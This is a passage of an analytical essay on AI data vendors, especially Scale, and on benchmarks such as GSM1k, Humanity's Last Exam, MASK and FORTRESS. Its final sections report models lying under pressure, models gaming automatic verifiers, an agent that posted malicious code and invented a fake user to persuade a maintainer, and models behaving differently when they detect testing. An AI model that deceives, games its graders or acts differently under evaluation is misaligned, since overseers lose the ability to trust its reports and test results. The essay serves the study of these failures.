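However, the timing doesn't establish the cause. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, less than two weeks before a16z published Wang's interview. Training methods and practice material improved at the same time, and each made the other more useful.

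DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model offers more direct evidence. The lab automatically created more than 1,800 environments and trained on about 85,000 tasks in all, many of them written by models. In one experiment, RL on the model-written general tasks improved scores on separate tests of tool use, while RL on only coding and search tasks did not. So agents did need the right kind of practice material, as Wang said, but experts didn't have to write each task.

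Depue thinks models would "surely" be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had the same amount of training data for those fields. He cites no experiment to support this. Software also has an advantage besides its data, because a program can run code and test it. Law has an enormous public record of judgments and statutes, yet Depue counts it among the fields that lag behind, which suggests that being able to check the answers matters too.

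### What if nobody can check the answer?

Developers can use marking schemes in these fields, and models can write some of those too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues, mostly at Scale, had one model write marking schemes for medical and scientific questions and another mark the answers. Training on these marks improved results on a medical test by up to roughly 30% in relative terms, compared with training on a single overall grade from a model. The schemes worked better when the model that wrote them had a good reference answer.

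Here experts supply reference answers instead of marking every answer, which saves much of their work but doesn't eliminate it. The quality of the result depends on the marking scheme, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing good work. Experts also disagree about what good work is. *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article on the data trade, reports that the grading rules vendors sell came from long, expensive arguments over this question inside American labs.

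Wang's claim about human experts holds up best here. It is less secure as a forecast, because each improvement seems to need less expert time than before.

### How much do developers pay for data?

Depue puts spending with outside data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the labs' own data work. Ali Ansari, who runs the vendor Micro1, put the figure at $10–15 billion in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, and expected it to reach nearly $100 billion within two years. As a seller, he has an incentive to be optimistic. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab.

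Depue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. To get there from $7 billion, it would have to nearly double every year for four years. His main reason is that data and compute are equally important, so labs should come to invest equally in both. That doesn't follow, because two equally important inputs can have very different prices.

He has a better argument, based on reliability. If a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. The last small improvements are worth the most, so labs may pay more and more for obscure data that fixes rare mistakes.

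For now, data costs much less than compute. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. Depue's $7 billion is at most about 2% of that. But those data centres also serve customers, so the comparison understates the relative cost of data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Spending $1 billion a year on data is substantial by comparison, at about a fifth of that amount.

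A small share of the budget can be evidence that an input matters little, but only under certain conditions. Suppose performance is

$$P = C^a D^b,$$

and a lab can buy as much compute $C$ and data $D$ as it likes at fixed prices. The best plan then gives data a share $b/(a+b)$ of the budget. A share of 2% would mean that doubling the data does far less than doubling the compute.

The inference fails if the two inputs have to be used together. A grader is useless without compute to run the attempts, and so is compute without tasks to attempt. In the extreme case, the budget shares depend only on prices and the required proportions, as with a car and its ignition key. The inference also fails if labs spend little on data because they can't find enough good data to buy. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites 18 interviews by Epoch AI that point to quality control as the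 main bottleneck.

### What do Scale's lost customers show?

The customer departures show more about Scale than about data. Google planned to leave over fears of leaks to Meta, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind cut ties with Scale, and that growth at Micro1, Mercor and Surge then sped up. Within months, Micro1's annualised revenue more than doubled to over $100 million.

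Surge had already overtaken Scale before the deal, with more than $1 billion in revenue in a year when Scale reportedly had $870 million. *Feeding the machine* describes Surge's recruiting as more targeted than Scale's and its quality controls as tighter. Scale could lose to a company that made better data even if Wang's thesis is entirely right.

As the weak claim would predict, labs largely moved their orders to other vendors instead of cancelling them. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* calls expert datasets one large reason models kept improving after labs scraped most of the web.

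The strong claim has less support. In another article, Palazzolo notes that labs have occasionally cut their spending on data vendors, and calls the vendors "not absolutely crucial". A lab would be unlikely to cut back on the input that limited it most, unless it was producing the data itself. The vendors are also in a weak position. Mercor received $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from a handful of AI developers. Roko's Basilisk reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor in March after a single security breach.

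### Should American companies sell data to Chinese labs?

American data companies take in roughly $500 million a year from China's six biggest AI labs, Forbes reported on 5 August 2026. According to Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the figure covers data labelling in general and does not list RL environments separately.

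The known sales account for only a small part of the total. Chinese labs supplied about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, which works out to $25–50 million a year if that quarter brought in at least half of the half-year revenue. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from China. The rest would have to come from companies such as Surge and Turing, for which no comparable figures are public.

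Even if the estimate is right, Chinese labs spend an average of about $83 million each, a twelfth of what a leading American lab reportedly spends. Yet Dagher says Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has come within reach of the American frontier. Spending on outside data therefore can't explain most of the difference between labs. bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026), a summary of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's visits to Chinese labs, notes that the labs tend to build their RL data instead of buying it.

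Chinese developers may also get some of the missing data by copying American models. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The foreword describes Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk. Those answers are synthetic data that pass on whatever American experts taught the models. But the companies that the foreword names as providing documents and briefings were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, none of which is a data vendor.

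Some politicians want the sales to stop. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes Representative Michael McCaul as saying that companies helping Chinese military-linked firms build better AI should not get US government contracts. Dagher argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. In *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online took McCaul's demand as a sign of American anxiety.

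Mercor declined to comment to Forbes in August, while Surge and AfterQuery said that they don't disclose their customers. None of the four companies that King names, including Turing, answered the New York Post. According to Куликова, in the Russian news report *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive confirmed in December that it had Chinese clients, after the founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised the company. He said these clients brought in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping them copy American models.

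Scale set out its position on 5 December in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026). Fenkell wrote that Scale has a long-standing policy of not selling data to Chinese labs or training models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. He welcomed the House committees' recommendation that Congress examine the sales, and said other military suppliers should meet the same standard.

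If Scale follows its own policy, a ban would cost it nothing and take revenue from its rivals. That is a reason to check its argument, but Scale seems to have given up business for its position. It turned away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024, a year before the Meta investment, while its competitors kept selling.

The main argument against restrictions, which the data consultant Sean Cai gave Forbes, is that they would hurt American open-source developers. Cai said only two or three labs can afford to build their own networks of experts, so smaller ones depend on vendors. A ban might also push Chinese labs towards local suppliers. Osawa reported in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that investors have already valued one Chinese competitor to Surge at $1 billion on just $30 million in orders.

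## Does Scale's data work make AI safer and easier to measure?

Scale's data can probably make a model safer by reducing the faults that Scale tests for. Its tests have also shown that some models' scores overstated their abilities. But a good score is weak evidence that a model is safe in general, especially when the company that wrote the test also sells the training data.

### Three claims about safety

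Scale's case for safety contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that developers teach a model most of its safe behaviour in post-training, so better data should make models safer. For example, a model's pre-training data may have included instructions for making a bomb, and the model learns to refuse requests for them mostly from examples and ratings in post-training.

Scale also claims that testing shows a developer which data to make next, as in the data foundry. Finally, Wang wrote in the funding post that measuring AI would "build confidence, drive adoption, and scale impact".

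That last claim is an argument for deployment at least as much as for safety. Testing protects people if a bad result can delay a release. If good results speed up adoption and bad ones have no consequences, testing could raise the total risk even as each model improves. The US government also had mixed motives. NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, said the institute's testing and guidelines would "help accelerate safe AI innovation".

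### What did Scale build?

Scale opened the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in November 2023, led by Summer Yue, who had led RLHF research for Google's Bard chatbot. According to Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023), each developer was writing its own safety guidelines, which was slow and gave inconsistent results. The lab planned to build tests that everyone could share.

In 2024 SEAL began publishing leaderboards based on expert-written questions, which it kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. The leaderboards now appear under the name Scale Labs and cover safety as well as ability. Scale is still adding tests, including one, written with clinicians, of how models respond to users in crisis.

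In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute made Scale AI its first authorised outside evaluator, FedScoop reported. The two would develop tests together. Any developer could volunteer a model for testing and decide whether to share the results, so it could withhold embarrassing ones. Scale argued that this would save governments the cost of building their own testing operations. The subjects Scale listed were maths, reasoning and coding, which are measures of ability rather than safety.

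Policy has since moved towards direct government testing. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the government evaluate models before release. There is no obvious public record of a model tested under Scale's agreement. Scale signed a separate memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, writing that trust is "earned through testing, transparency, and collaboration" (Scale AI, 2025).

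### Can new questions expose inflated scores?

GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems that developers long used to measure reasoning. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and many researchers suspected that the test problems had leaked into the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

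The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When the Scale team asked annotators to pick the one new problem out of five, the annotators were right 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier.

Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new problems. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on both sets, chance would produce a gap of more than about three percentage points only one time in twenty, so the largest drops are real. Models with bigger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems ($r^2 = 0.36$), which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems.

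The best models' scores barely dropped on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that strong models had learned to reason well enough that any leaked questions didn't matter. Contamination had inflated some scores, but the models could still do arithmetic. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that did 6% worse on the new problems, solved more than half of them.

GSM1k doesn't measure a model's safety, but its method can also be applied to safety tests. If safety questions leak into training data, a model may learn to refuse those requests and still answer similar ones.

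### What does a very hard exam measure?

Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring close to the maximum on older tests. They gathered 2,500 questions from experts around the world and kept another set private to detect overfitting (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Contributors first tried each question on leading models, and only questions the models got wrong went on to human review.

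When Humanity's Last Exam launched, OpenAI's o1 had the top score, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis later listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on its leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version.

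The research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the original biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Selecting questions that models failed probably made this worse, because a correct response looked like a failure when the official answer was wrong.

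In *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The faults ranged from wrong answers to unclear notation, so not every repaired or uncertain question had a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. Alibaba builds models too, so it has an interest in the exam's results, but it published the revised questions for others to check.

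These errors also make human scores hard to interpret. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. If 29% of the official biology and chemistry answers are wrong, someone who answered every question in those subjects correctly would score about 71%.

Humanity's Last Exam measures ability. A model that knows more chemistry may be more useful to a student and more dangerous in the hands of a poisoner, but its score doesn't separate the two. Phan and colleagues cautioned that a high score would not show that a model could do research on its own. Governments can use the scores to see that models are becoming more capable, which is useful for safety, but they can't use them to predict how a model will behave.

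### Do more capable models lie less?

MASK, another joint project of Scale and the Center for AI Safety, is much closer to a safety test. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate honesty from accuracy. A model lies when it says something that contradicts its own belief, so a model that repeats a false statement it believes is inaccurate but honest.

For example, it is true that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers ask the model about this neutrally, several times and from different angles. If its answers agree, the testers treat them as its belief $B$. Separately, they give it a reason to say otherwise, perhaps by having it write a press statement for someone who needs the rate to look low. Another model extracts the claim $S$ from that response, and the test records a lie if $S \neq B$.

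Ren and colleagues ran more than 1,500 such cases on 30 models and left 500 of the cases unpublished. Grok 2 lied in 63% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46%. Answers that were neither lies nor plainly honest were mostly evasions. Evasions don't count as lies, so a developer could improve its model's score by training it to evade questions.

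Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues concluded that design decisions and fine-tuning probably explained why some models were more honest. This supports the claim that safe behaviour comes largely from post-training, but they didn't compare models trained on different data. They also tried two remedies on older Llama models, neither of which required experts to write new examples. Instructing one model to be honest raised its honesty by 12.2%, and adjusting another's internal representations raised its honesty by 13.1%.

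MASK has been useful outside Scale. For example, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses it to test a method for making models more honest.

### Testing, training and retesting Nemotron

Scale's best evidence that its data makes models safer is its work on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models. In October 2026 NVIDIA and its partners released a set of tests for the risks businesses take when they use open models. Some of those risks had no public test, so Scale wrote tests for them, tested the models, trained them on the weaknesses it found and tested them again. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) gives the results.

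A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. Scale therefore paired each request that the model should refuse with a similar one that it should complete. For example, a request to sort job applicants by religion might be paired with a request to sort them by relevant experience.

| What Scale measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score on FORTRESS (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
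| Requests to sort applicants by religion, immigration status or age that the model declined | 8% | 59% |
| Hidden instructions meant to waste computing power that the model resisted | 47% | 93% |

FORTRESS is Scale's own test of whether a model will help with harmful requests, including ones about chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. According to Scale Labs' *Fortress*, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request, such as whether the answer contains a usable step. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the risk score is the average percentage of yes votes. The margin of error for most models is two or three points, so noise alone would not explain a drop of 10.5 points.

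The pairing matters because models differ in how they trade safety against usefulness. On the same leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 12.96 but refused 21% of harmless requests. DeepSeek R1 refused almost none but had a risk score of 74.39.

On the hiring test, the trained Nemotron still completed 99.8% of the lawful tasks, so it had not learned to refuse indiscriminately. It also got better at declining discriminatory requests about tenants, which its training did not cover. But it still failed to decline 41% of the discriminatory hiring requests. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless requests were refused on FORTRESS after training, so it is unclear whether the lower risk score came with more of these refusals.

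Each round of training used little compute. For FORTRESS, Scale combined material from its own experts with synthetic tasks, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Scale also didn't compare its data with a similar amount of data from a cheaper source.

Scale also used post-training to make a Nemotron model better at research, raising its scores by 7 to 11 points on four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. The model could search the web, where some pages contain copies of the exam answers, so Scale checked more than 54,000 runs and blocked the copies it found. The gains remained after this sensible precaution, which shows that a model can find a public test's answers while taking it as well as during training.

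### Can Scale judge its own customers?

Scale sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, so it has a reason to please them. It also has a reason to write tests that reveal faults its data can fix. For Nemotron, Scale wrote several of the tests, supplied training data, reported the results and invited readers to buy the service.

Meta's 49% stake makes the problem worse, because Scale also ranks Meta's models. But the conflict is older than that deal, since Meta and NVIDIA both invested in Scale's 2024 funding round.

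The rankings don't appear to favour Meta. Meta's Muse Spark was tied for 22nd on FORTRESS, and its older Llama 4 Maverick had a risk score of 40.09, far worse than the leading models. Scale has also worked on its best-known tests with the Center for AI Safety and published many of the questions, which allowed outsiders to find the mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam.

Private questions prevent that kind of checking. They make it harder for developers to cheat, but everyone else has to trust that the official answers are right and that Scale keeps the questions away from its own staff who make training data for the same developers. Sending a question to a company's model also reveals it to that company. Zhang and colleagues faced this risk with GSM1k, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the full set by June 2025, which is a good compromise.

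Independent testers would be better still. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers, and CAISI, which doesn't sell data, can also test models.

### What about faults that nobody tests for?

Training on the faults that a test finds will improve the test score more than it improves the model. Suppose a model can cause harm in many ways, all equally common, and a test covers half of them. If training removes 90% of the harms the test covers and none of the others, the measured risk falls by 90% but the real risk falls by only 45%.

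Rare faults are hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test with 500 requests has about a 5% chance of finding one. A service that handles a million such requests a day would produce about 100 dangerous answers a day.

The tenant result is the best evidence against this objection, because the training improved behaviour that it hadn't directly targeted. But tenant screening is similar to hiring. The result would be more impressive if training a model not to discriminate also made it less likely to help with fraud. NVIDIA, which recommends the same cycle of testing and training, acknowledges that "there is always residual risk".

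Passing a test once doesn't show that a model is reliable either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants. The questions weren't about safety, but a model that refuses a harmful request 98% of the time may still give in to someone who keeps rephrasing it.

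### Can models learn to please the grader?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now sits on its board, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models learn to game the grading as they become more capable. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example of a Claude agent in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code online to complete its task, then invented a user to persuade the person in charge of the software that the code was reasonable.

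*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a paper quoted in the newsletter *writing AI constitutions, commentary on Mythos and superintelligence, current AIs seem misaligned*, gives more direct evidence about training. Models had to work out a general rule from examples, and a program checked their answers. Models trained with this kind of automatic grading stopped working out the rule and passed the check in other ways.

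This is a serious problem for a company that sells graders. On MASK, the automatic grading agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, which is good enough to compare models. Using it as a training signal would be riskier, because about one verdict in seven would differ from a person's and a model could learn to exploit those differences. FORTRESS uses three judges, so a majority can overrule one judge's unusual verdict, but it can't correct an error that all three make.

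Scale's paired requests show that better graders help. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects such improvements to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Scale's work could therefore be valuable for several years without solving the problem of control, which worries him most.

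Private questions stop a model from memorising answers, but they are little use here because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Christiano said systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Ren and colleagues tried to make MASK less obvious by avoiding placeholder names such as "ABC Company". That probably helped with the models of early 2025, but a more capable model may notice subtler signs. Catching a model that behaves differently when tested would take evidence from ordinary use, which a fixed set of questions can't provide.
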